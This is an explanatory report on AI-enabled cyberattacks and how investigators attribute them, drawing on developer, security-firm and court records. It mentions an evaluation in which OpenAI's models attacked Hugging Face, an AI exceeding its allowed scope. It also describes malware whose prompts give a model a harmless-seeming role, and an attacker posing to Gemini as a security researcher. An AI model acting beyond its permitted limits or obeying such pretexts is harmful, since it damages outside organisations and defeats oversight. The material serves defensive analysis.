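# Who carries out AI-enabled cyberattacks: criminals, states, staff of AI developers, and what incident reports show

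## What counts as an AI-enabled cyberattack, and who could be behind one

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from, disrupt or take control of a computer system without its owner's permission. People have carried out cyberattacks for decades with ordinary software, such as scanners that look for weak points and programs that guess passwords. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI model does part of the work. These models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text and computer code on request, and can also run the code if someone connects them to the right tools.

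Permission matters to the definition because many companies pay testers to break into their systems, using the same software and models as thieves. Beyond that, official definitions differ. The *Cyber Attack* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of security terms lists four definitions from different government documents. The broadest covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system or its information. Another requires "malicious activity". A definition of military origin covers only actions that visibly degrade, disrupt or destroy something, which excludes secretly copying a ministry's files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber attack* entry is narrower still, covering only deliberate acts that seriously compromise national security, stability or economic prosperity.

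The choice among these definitions matters because some recent attacks had no attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own models had acted during an evaluation. A definition that requires malice or a deliberate act arguably excludes this incident, because nobody intended it, while the broad NIST definition includes it. The NIST definition is better for asking who is behind attacks, because the others would rule out some answers before anyone looked at the evidence.

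Two related subjects fall outside the definition used here. The first is attacks on AI systems. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security firm Sophos, separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. It points out that a statistic such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if it counts both phishing emails written by a chatbot and coding assistants that accidentally installed a poisoned software package. Only the phishing emails are AI-enabled under this definition. Some attacks both use and target AI, as when thieves use one model to break into a company that sells access to another. The second subject is misuse of AI that involves no intrusion, disruption or extortion by computer. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers seven kinds of misuse, including propaganda and weapons development, and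 only one of them is cyber operations.

### How much of the work the model did

"Part of the work" could mean a single answered question or nearly the whole attack. Four degrees are worth telling apart:

1. Advice. The model answers questions and a person does everything else. An attacker asks a chatbot which known flaws affect a certain brand of firewall.
2. Tool-writing. The model produces something that a person then uses. An attacker has a model write a program that collects saved passwords from a browser, and installs it on a victim's laptop.
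3. Directed execution. The model runs commands on a system, but a person chooses each one. An attacker tells the model to log in to a server and list the files, reads the list, and decides what to copy.
4. Agent operation. A person sets a goal, and an agent (a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps by itself) works out the steps and takes them. An attacker names a company and asks for its customer database.

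Other scales divide AI use differently. Sophos has three categories, ranging from attacks that a person carries out with AI as a tool to attacks that the AI carries out toward a goal set by a person. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, based on the grading of self-driving cars, ranging from no tools to a system that handles every task without human intervention. The most important distinction for the question of who was behind an attack is who chose the next step, and that changes between directed execution and agent operation.

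Investigators commonly describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each known technique an identifying number. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) points out that the catalogue has no numbers for an agent chaining stages together or deciding to change course. Two attacks can therefore have identical entries even though a person typed every command in one and an agent ran the other unattended.

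The degrees also fit individual stages of an attack better than whole attacks. An operator might break in by hand and then, as Sophos notes, have an agent explore the network. Some cases fall between two degrees. LameHug, malware that appeared in 2025, contacted a language model while running on a victim's machine and requested commands suited to that machine. The model wrote the commands, as in tool-writing, but no person read them before they ran. Sophos puts LameHug in its middle category. On the four-degree scale, neither "tool-writing" nor "agent operation" is quite right, so it is probably best to describe what happened.

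An attack with a high degree of autonomy is not necessarily skilful. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs. An agent can run all night without achieving anything, and an attacker can break into a bank's network using one good piece of advice from an AI.

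Even when an AI agent acts with a high degree of autonomy, there is still a human attacker. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts older hacking tools, which passively carried out a person's intent, with agents to which people hand over important decisions. This changes how attacks run, but someone who tells an agent to rob a company has still decided to rob it. The exception is an attack during testing, where people set the model a task and did not intend an attack on anyone outside the test.

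### Four parties that "who" can mean

The question of who carried out an attack may have several correct answers. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a US Department of Defense report, distinguishes the "adversary operator", who conducts the intrusion, from the "adversary customer", who stands to benefit from it. The two may be the same person. A customer with money can direct several operators, each with different tools, against the same victim.

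The operator is the person or group that directs the attack. The sponsor is the government, company or client on whose behalf the operator works. "Sponsor" is slightly narrower than the Diamond Model's "customer", because a customer can profit from a theft without having asked for it.

Commercial AI models bring in two more parties, the company that trained the model (the developer) and the owner of the account or API key that an operator normally needs to use it. An API key is a secret code that lets software use the model at the key owner's expense. The owner may be the operator or a stranger who doesn't know the key has been stolen. Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing a key, because the attacker's activity then looks like the owner's.

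The operator, sponsor, key owner and developer can all be different parties, as an invented case shows. A building firm, the sponsor, pays a freelance hacker to get a rival's bid for a bridge contract. The hacker, who is the operator, finds an API key that a small maker of dental software left in a public code file. He uses the key to run an AI company's agent and tells it to get into the rival's email, where it copies the bid. The AI company's investigators find the dental-software maker's name in their logs, and the rival's security staff find an unfamiliar network address. A newspaper might report, with some truth, that the AI company's model broke into the rival. But neither the logs nor the network address identifies the freelancer or the building firm, the only parties who wanted the bid stolen.

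Real cases can involve more than four parties. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes attacks in which one group breaks in and another takes over, and the two may have different sponsors. Someone other than the developer may also host the model. The LameHug malware sent its requests to a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was running on Hugging Face's service, but neither company was the operator. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group known as APT28.

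Writers can easily blur the difference between an account and a person. Guru and colleagues, who study accounts that Anthropic banned, call them "accounts" in some sentences and "actors" in others. One person can hold several accounts, and a group can share one. A developer can also ban an account without ever learning whose it was. Anthropic writes on its *Threat Intelligence* page that its investigators work out who is behind the activity "where the evidence allows".

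### The classes of attacker

Five classes cover most of what people have in mind when they ask who is behind these attacks.

External criminals attack for money, without using any access that comes from a job at an AI developer. They range from lone fraudsters to organised extortion groups, and include AI developer staff who attack for money using an ordinary public account. Politically motivated individuals, often called hacktivists, attack to advance a cause. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, lists defacing websites and flooding them with traffic as typical methods, but the definition doesn't limit hacktivists to these.

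State actors are operators whom a government employs or directs. Because this is hard to prove, this report also calls an operator state-linked if some evidence connects the attack to a government without establishing employment or direction. Groups that Anthropic describes as "suspected state-sponsored groups" count as state-linked until there is stronger evidence, because their sponsorship is only suspected.

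Staff insiders are employees or contractors of an AI developer who deliberately misuse the access their job gives them. They might be able to use models that the public cannot, use versions without the usual safeguards, or switch off monitoring.

Test attacks are attacks that models in training or evaluation carry out on real outside systems without any person intending it. They are a type of event more than a type of attacker, but they belong in the comparison because an AI model attacked a real organisation.

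The classes are not all defined by the same criterion, so they can overlap. Criminals and hacktivists differ in motive, but a state actor is defined by an employer, a staff insider by a kind of access, and a test attack by the absence of intent. For example, an engineer at an AI developer who takes money from a foreign intelligence service and uses an internal model to attack that service's targets is a staff insider who also works for a state. Recording operator and sponsor separately resolves the overlap, with the staff insider as operator and the government as sponsor. Spyware vendors, which Anthropic lists alongside criminals and state-sponsored groups, also need separate entries for operator and sponsor, because a vendor may run the attack for a government client.

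Breach statistics use a different division. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents by the US telecoms company, sorts those responsible by their relation to the victim, as External, Internal or Partner (suppliers and others who do business with the victim). Criminal gangs and governments both count as External, together with acts of God and "random chance". A model that attacks during a test has no category of its own. In 2024 Verizon joked in *VERIS Actors* that, despite some pressure, it would not be adding "Evil AGI" to the list. Under the current definitions, a test attack would presumably count as External, or as Partner if the victim did business with the developer.

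### Insider to whom?

Whether someone is an insider depends on which organisation is meant. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as a person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The threat is that this person will use that access or knowledge to harm the same organisation. An AI-enabled attack involves at least two organisations, the victim and the AI developer, and a person can be an insider at one but not the other.

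| Invented case | To the victim, a bank | To the AI developer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk uses a public chatbot to help steal from the bank | Insider | External actor | External criminal |
| An engineer at the AI developer uses an unreleased model to rob the bank | External actor | Insider | Staff insider |
| The same engineer robs the bank from home with an ordinary paid account | External actor | Employee, but without misuse of job access | External criminal |
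| A stranger robs the bank with a stolen API key | External actor | External actor | External criminal |

The bank clerk case is the one most likely to cause confusion. A newspaper could fairly call it an insider attack that used AI, but it is not evidence about how people who work at AI companies behave. Neither are Verizon's figures for its Internal category, which counts the victims' own staff. That category also includes honest mistakes. Verizon's examples of threat actors include an employee who leaves sensitive documents in an airline seat pocket.

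CISA and Verizon classify former staff differently. CISA's definition of an insider covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access, while Verizon lists former employees as External. If a dismissed engineer attacked a company using an old password that still worked, CISA would count it as an insider attack and Verizon as an external one.

An employee who copies an AI company's secret files onto a memory stick has betrayed the employer and may have committed a serious crime, but the theft is an AI-enabled cyberattack only if an AI model did some of the work.

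### The question

This report covers which kinds of actors directed cyberattacks in which an AI model did part of the work, and how well published records show this. We use "directed" to refer first to the operator. Who sponsored the operator is a further question that may have no public answer. In a test attack, nobody directed the model to attack, so the party to identify is the developer that ran the test.

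Each case needs evidence that a model took part and that a particular kind of operator was in charge. The evidence for one can be excellent while evidence for the other is missing. For example, a developer's logs may contain every command an agent ran without identifying its user, and a court may convict a named hacker without anyone having established what the AI contributed. The published records come from AI developers, security firms, courts and victims, who count different things. In Anthropic's count, Guru and colleagues count banned accounts. Verizon counts incidents, which are events that compromise an information asset, and breaches, which are incidents where data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised. An operator with six banned accounts who tried to break into forty companies and stole data from two would add six to Anthropic's count and at most two to Verizon's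 count of breaches.

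## Where the evidence comes from, and how it shows that AI was used

An AI-enabled attack can leave evidence with both the company that runs the model and the victim. Few investigators get to examine both sets of evidence, and most published accounts rely on only one.

### What each kind of record covers

An AI developer that offers its model as an online service can read what a customer typed and what the model answered, and it has account details such as the payment method and network address. If the customer was running an agent, the developer can also see the commands the agent issued and what the attacked machine returned. That is presumably how Anthropic could report that one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion collective, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The developer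 can't see what an attacker does without the model. For example, Anthropic writes only that the attackers of an energy company "claimed" they could remotely control car chargers in customers' homes, which the company would be better placed to check.

Google has an unusually wide view of attacks because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on both sources. It describes a hacking group, UNC6418, that used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts with phishing. Another group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan. Google saw no direct attack on those people, although the group soon included similar targets in a campaign. The evidence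 linking Gemini use to an attack is therefore stronger for UNC6418, since Temp.HEX's prompts may only have been background research.

Most developers have a narrower view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack, so each developer may see only part of it. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, rather than as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 banned accounts because there was enough detail about them to analyse.

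Security firms and incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after a break-in, start with the victim's systems. They can examine the malware, the commands that ran and the network traffic, and can often establish what the attacker took, but they rarely see the attacker's own computer. If someone asked a chatbot how to get past a firewall and then typed the commands by hand, the victim's records would look the same as if that person had read a manual. An incident report that doesn't mention AI is therefore weak evidence that the attacker didn't use it.

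Court records can link a named person to particular prompts, because police with a warrant can search a suspect's devices and demand chat histories from a developer. But computer-crime laws generally punish unauthorised access or damage regardless of the tool used, so prosecutors seldom need to prove that a model was involved and may leave it out. Court records also cover only people the police have caught, often years after the attack, and an indictment is an allegation until it is tested at trial.

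Official advisories are warnings in which government agencies such as CISA describe how a group operates and how to detect it. The agencies may have intelligence and confidential reports from victims that no company has. They usually keep that material secret, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

Databases of AI incidents largely repackage news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles into entries with AI-generated summaries. The number of entries is not a count of attacks. One entry, OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, is about the publication of a report by the security firm CrowdStrike. That report covers attacks by several groups, but the monitor records it as one incident. Another entry, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), covers research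 software that harmed nobody.

### Three ways to establish that a model took part

The developer's logs are the most direct evidence of AI use, because they contain the conversation itself. Whether the conversation was part of an attack can be much less clear, because a real security researcher might type much the same thing as an attacker. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a group it places in China, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool, and then had the model analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States.

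An investigator can also find malware that contacts a model while it is running. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that the security company ESET first identified, works this way:

1. It makes a text description of everything on the phone's screen.
2. It sends the description to Gemini, together with a goal and a built-in prompt that gives the model a harmless role.
3. Gemini replies with an action and a position on the screen.
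4. The malware imitates a finger tapping or swiping there, and repeats the process.

The program contains its instructions to the model, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it uses AI, even without access to Google's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a component named "GeminiAutomationAgent".

HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, sends Gemini a prompt to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. It then compiles the program and runs it in the computer's memory, without saving the downloaded file to disk. Because the prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know its purpose, as Google notes, the malware is better evidence in this case than a log of the prompt.

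However, a malware sample doesn't prove that anyone used it on a victim. All the HONESTCUE samples came from a single user of VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported in November 2025 that attackers were using other AI-calling malware in active operations.

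The remaining method is to look for signs in the attacker's code that a model wrote it. These signs vary greatly in strength. COINBAIT, a kit for making fake cryptocurrency-exchange pages, contained a component called "lovableSupabase" and loaded its images from lovable.app. Lovable is a service that uses AI to build websites from written descriptions, so these traces are strong evidence that the attacker used it. CANFAIL, malware that Google links to suspected Russian attackers, contains comments saying that certain blocks of code do nothing. Google thinks the attacker asked a model for filler to hide the malicious parts, and the model added the comments. This seems right, since a person using filler to hide malicious code would have little reason to label it. The evidence for LONGSTREAM, another program from the same set of attacks, is weaker. The program checks the computer's daylight-saving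 setting 32 times for no useful purpose, but a person could have produced that repetition by copying and pasting.

Investigators can sometimes describe the attacker's instructions to the model as well as the style of the code. A prompt is much stronger evidence of AI use than tidy comments in the code. CyberInsider's summary of Google's tracker for the third quarter of 2026 describes a break-in to an organisation's cloud systems in which the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents.

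### Google's zero-day case

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no fix. Prominent cybercriminals had together planned to use this one against many targets at once. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

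Google had "high confidence", based on the script, that the criminals had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. The script contained many docstrings, which are explanations that programmers place inside Python code. It included a severity score for the flaw on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and Google judged that a model had made the score up. The layout looked like a textbook example, with detailed help menus and a neat piece of code for coloured text.

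The evidence that AI helped write the script is much better than the evidence that it helped find the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models write half of all exploit scripts, and that 80% of model-written scripts and 10% of human-written ones have features like these. Among 100 scripts, 40 by models and 5 by people would have the features, so a script with them would have an 89% chance (40 in 45) of being written by a model. But the features would be just as common if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, so they don't help to establish who or what found it.

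As evidence that AI discovered the flaw, Google points to the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the two-factor rule. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such mistakes, whereas language models are good at comparing what a programmer intended with what the code allows. This makes discovery by AI plausible, but human reviewers also find contradictory rules, and criminals can buy flaws from whoever found them.

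The same traces can also appear in a script for other reasons. Programming courses teach people to write docstrings, and Python's standard tools produce help menus with little effort. The attacker might have adapted a public script that a stranger wrote with AI. Someone could also add chatty comments to mislead investigators. The severity score is harder to account for, because nobody would have published an official score for a flaw that the maker didn't know about. But anyone can work one out with a free online calculator, and someone selling an exploit has a reason to advertise how severe it is.

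These alternatives are all less likely than a criminal asking a model for code, which millions of programmers do every day. "High confidence" is reasonable for the claim that AI was used to write the script, but it seems too strong for the claim that AI was used to find the flaw, given the evidence Google described.

Google also said that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but gave no reason. Google is the best judge because it can search its own logs, although customers sometimes reach a model through an intermediary. For example, a criminal service called Xanthorox advertised its own private AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. If Google is right about the zero-day script, either another developer has the relevant logs or no one does.

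### PromptLock, ransomware without a criminal

In August 2025, the Slovak company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal and named the program PromptLock. The program sent built-in prompts to gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and ran the scripts the model returned. The scripts listed the files on a computer, inspected them, copied some off the machine and encrypted them.

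ESET correctly reported that PromptLock used AI. It also wrote that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack, and its press release of 27 August called it a proof of concept. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed this. For example, Tom's Hardware published *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* with the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

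The people behind PromptLock were engineers at New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that, like PromptLock, was written in the Go language and used built-in prompts to get a model to write scripts in another language, Lua. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model could carry out every stage of a ransomware attack after the break-in, from searching a computer to writing the ransom note, without a person's help. They tested the prototype on simulated personal, company and industrial systems.

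The NYU researchers contacted ESET, which added an update on 3 September saying that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from the university's engineering school, is more definite. It says that ESET learned where the ransomware came from two days after its announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the date of the update unless ESET waited several days to publish it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the researchers had uploaded the program themselves.

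PromptLock therefore had no victim, and its author belongs to none of the classes of attacker. This is a good reason to ask where a sample came from before counting it as an attack, because the person who uploads a file to VirusTotal may be a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus programs detect it, or a doctoral student. ESET's update still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true of the software, although nobody had used it to hold anything to ransom.

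### The paper that said AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

A larger error began with *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April 2025 from the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper stated that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. Its body instead reports that 80.83% of 2,811 recorded attacks came from groups that use AI. The paper counts every attack by any group it lists as an AI user. If one member of the LockBit gang had used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, this method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks in 2024.

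The total of 2,811 is also not what it appears to be. The paper calls it the total number of recorded ransomware events. A later table gives yearly figures for ten selected groups, and their 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | On the paper's list of AI users? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
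| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| All ten | 2,811 | 2,272 attacks by the eight listed groups |

Dividing 2,272 by 2,811 gives 80.83%, so the famous figure is the share of ten gangs' attacks that eight of them carried out. The calculation leaves out attacks by every other ransomware group, and nobody had examined the 2,272 attacks for signs of AI.

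The evidence that the eight groups used AI is uneven. For Funksec, the paper cites research by the security firm Check Point with "powered by AI" in its title. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about 2025 and can't support a claim about 2024. Elsewhere the paper presents WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both outbreaks happened in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the malware spread by following fixed instructions.

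The number spread before anyone publicly checked it this way. In September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Security researchers later criticised the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it gave no evidence that they used AI. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the method. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying that it was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Those points may well be right, but the paper had presented its figure as a measurement.

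### Models without logs, and companies with something to sell

PromptLock also shows the largest gap in developers' records. OpenAI trained the model, but the program ran it on a private machine, so OpenAI had no prompts to read and no account to ban. Raz and colleagues chose openly downloadable models partly because they expected companies selling online access to models to block ransomware requests and cancel the keys or suspend the accounts of anyone who kept asking. If developers' bans pushed criminals to run models on private machines, the number of banned accounts could fall while the number of attacks stayed the same.

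It is hard to know how often attackers use AI models they run themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in February 2026 that attackers struggled to build their own models and relied on established commercial ones, as Xanthorox did. But Google could identify what Xanthorox ran on because part of it was Gemini. Google would be much less likely to notice a criminal using a downloaded model, so the finding probably understates private use. Security firms can fill some of this gap by investigating attacks from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

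Attackers who use commercial models can also obscure their activity by stealing API keys or spreading requests over many accounts. One group that Google links to China used a tool that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. A developer looking at any one account might see only a few ordinary questions.

Nearly all the companies that publish this evidence have a commercial interest in it. ESET sells antivirus software. Two of the MIT paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and the paper urged executives to adopt AI-based risk management. Google's May report opens by inviting readers to request a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service, then describes Google's own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws.

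A report about criminals using its model embarrasses an AI developer, but it also advertises how capable the model is and how watchful the company is. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September 2026 report while planning to sell shares to the public. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for much of the evidence that comes from prompts, since only Anthropic can read its customers' conversations. It is less fair for malware, since researchers can publish details that let others check it. ESET, for example, published digital fingerprints of seven PromptLock samples, which let other researchers identify and examine the files.

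A company's commercial interest doesn't make its findings false, and some findings go against that interest. Google gained little by disclosing that HONESTCUE relied on Gemini. Findings that suit the company and that outsiders can't check deserve more caution. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and credited their safeguards. All the cyberattacks in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers, and the published cases don't show which.

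## How an attack is traced to a person, a group or a government

Attribution is the inference from evidence to whoever was behind an attack. An answer to "who" can be more or less complete, so it helps to think of attribution as a ladder with five rungs:

1. Account. Which account or API key sent requests to the AI model? The developer can look this up in its logs.
2. Machine. Which computers did the attack come from? Investigators use network addresses and the records of companies that rent out servers.
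3. Person. Who was at the keyboard? A reused nickname, a payment or a seized laptop can link an account or machine to a human being.
4. Group. Who else was involved, and what other attacks have they carried out? Investigators look for servers, private code and methods that several attacks have in common.
5. Sponsor. On whose behalf did the group act? The best evidence is an order, a payment or an employment record. Analysts who have none of these usually reason from the choice of victims.

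Evidence from one stage of attribution may be useless at the next. Police, for example, can arrest a hacker without learning who paid for the attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from asking how an attack worked to asking who was responsible and why.

One investigation traced break-ins to a person and then to a government. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, noticed that someone using the nickname "cpyy" had taken part in a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration data linked the nickname to a person called Chen Ping, but Hartley might not have identified Chen's employer without an online photo album he found. A folder in it named "office" contained pictures of military hats and buildings. Hartley matched them to an address in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the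 People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

Investigators don't always get such a lucky find, and digital evidence alone seldom identifies a sponsor. In 1998, US officials discovered that intruders were copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. According to Rid and Buchanan, the investigators supplemented the forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. This wider evidence, of a kind no AI developer has, let them attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

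Many published attributions name a group without naming anyone in it, because analysts have clustered attacks with similar tools, servers and victims and given the cluster a label. In the Hugging Face intrusion, there was no human attacker to identify, because nobody directed OpenAI's models to attack.

### What the usual clues establish

The Diamond Model describes each step of an attack by four features: the adversary, the victim, the capability (tools and techniques) and the infrastructure (the servers, addresses and accounts that the attacker works through). Analysts fill in what they know and use it to look for the rest. For example, an address in one victim's logs may lead them to malware that contacts the same address, and that malware may lead them to other victims. Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary feature to be empty for most steps, at least at first.

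They also distinguish infrastructure that the attacker owns or fully controls from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, who may not know about the attack. A victim typically sees only the intermediary. If a hospital's logs contain the address of a bakery's computer, someone has probably hijacked that computer. The address is still useful, because attackers reuse infrastructure to save money. If the same computer appears in an attack on a law firm, the two attacks may have the same operator.

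Shared code can also connect attacks if the code is rare. A password-guessing tool that anyone can download is very weak evidence of a connection. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two programs shared key modules that were not widely available.

Attackers' working hours give a rough idea of where they are. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors alleged that they had switched off parts of their control system overnight, at weekends and during lunch, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. But Taipei, Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Shanghai. Language is also a rough clue. Careto, a spying program that the security firm Kaspersky exposed in 2014, contained Spanish slang and came from machines with Spanish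 settings, but Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries.

The choice of victims can suggest a motive and sometimes a sponsor. Rid and Buchanan associate stolen card numbers with organised crime and stolen military plans with intelligence agencies. They also advise investigators to take the possibility of an insider more seriously if the attack required proprietary knowledge that outsiders would struggle to get.

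The best clues tend to be mistakes, since a single mistake can identify a person. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had also used to ask for technical help. His request for help included an email address containing his real name.

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make someone else look responsible. Rid and Buchanan consider both language and working hours easy to fake. But some fakes take more effort than others. Adding a Russian comment to a program takes seconds, whereas keeping Shanghai office hours for two years takes discipline, and getting another group's private source code may require hacking that group. Investigators should therefore give more weight to clues that would have been hard to plant.

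Investigators should also be wary of evidence that confirms what they already suspected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out an attack. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered it, even without good evidence of a link.

### What a confidence level means

Analysts usually state their confidence in an attribution as low, moderate or high, but there is no common scale, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high". Caltagirone and colleagues attach a separate confidence value to every feature of an attack and deliberately leave each organisation to define it.

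A confidence level also applies only to a particular claim. Google's "high confidence" that criminals used AI for the zero-day script, for example, did not extend to who the criminals were. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that an account's registered owner was using it, 90% sure of that owner's identity, 80% sure that this person belongs to a certain group, and 70% sure that the group works for a certain government. If each judgement depends on the one before, the chance that all four are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%. Direct evidence, such as an intercepted order from the government, could link the attack to that government without these steps.

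Real investigators rarely have such numbers, and Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical notation, including the Diamond Model's, can make an attribution look more precise than it is. They prefer analysts to state their uncertainty in words. Readers can still read too much into a phrase like "consistent with a North Korean operation", which means only that the evidence doesn't contradict that explanation. The same evidence may fit several other explanations equally well.

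### Three cases from October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI described three sets of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned for supporting cyberattacks. The main pieces of evidence reach different rungs:

| Accounts | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language | An email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages | Group: links an account to a phishing campaign |
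| Chinese-language | Code resembled malware that security firms had already described | Group |
| Chinese-language | Targets included Taiwan's chip industry and critics of the Chinese Communist Party | Sponsor, but only by inference from motive |
| Korean-language | Prompts in Korean, and activity that fitted the time zones of China and Korea | A language and a region, but no particular person or group |
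| Korean-language | Overlap with a published report on attacks against embassies | Group, if the published report is right |
| Russian-language | Posts about the activity in a Telegram channel for criminal groups | Group, loosely: a criminal community |

The email address is the most direct link, because whoever controlled the mailbox probably both opened the ChatGPT account and sent the phishing messages. But thieves share hijacked mailboxes and a sender's address can be forged, so the account holder and the phisher could be different people. OpenAI also wrote "reportedly", so it was relying on someone else's report of the phishing, and it mentioned this link for "at least one" account rather than all of them. An email address also doesn't provide a real name.

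The code adds a second, separate link. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the case study on the Chinese-language accounts, reports that the operators asked for help moving malware from plain to encrypted WebSockets, a type of continuous connection between two computers. Security staff on the victims' side saw a similar change in a program called GOVERSHELL. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes five versions of it, which progressed from basic commands to encrypted WebSocket and HTTPS connections. Many malware developers add encryption, so the match isn't proof, but it is more persuasive alongside the other similarities OpenAI found between the operators' code and GOVERSHELL.

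OpenAI concluded that the operators had "hallmarks consistent with" work to meet Chinese intelligence requirements, but it did not name a person or agency. The security firm Volexity calls the group UTA0388. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, Volexity believes the group acts in the interests of the Chinese state, partly because it focuses on Asian politics and its development environment used Simplified Chinese. On this evidence, the group counts as state-linked.

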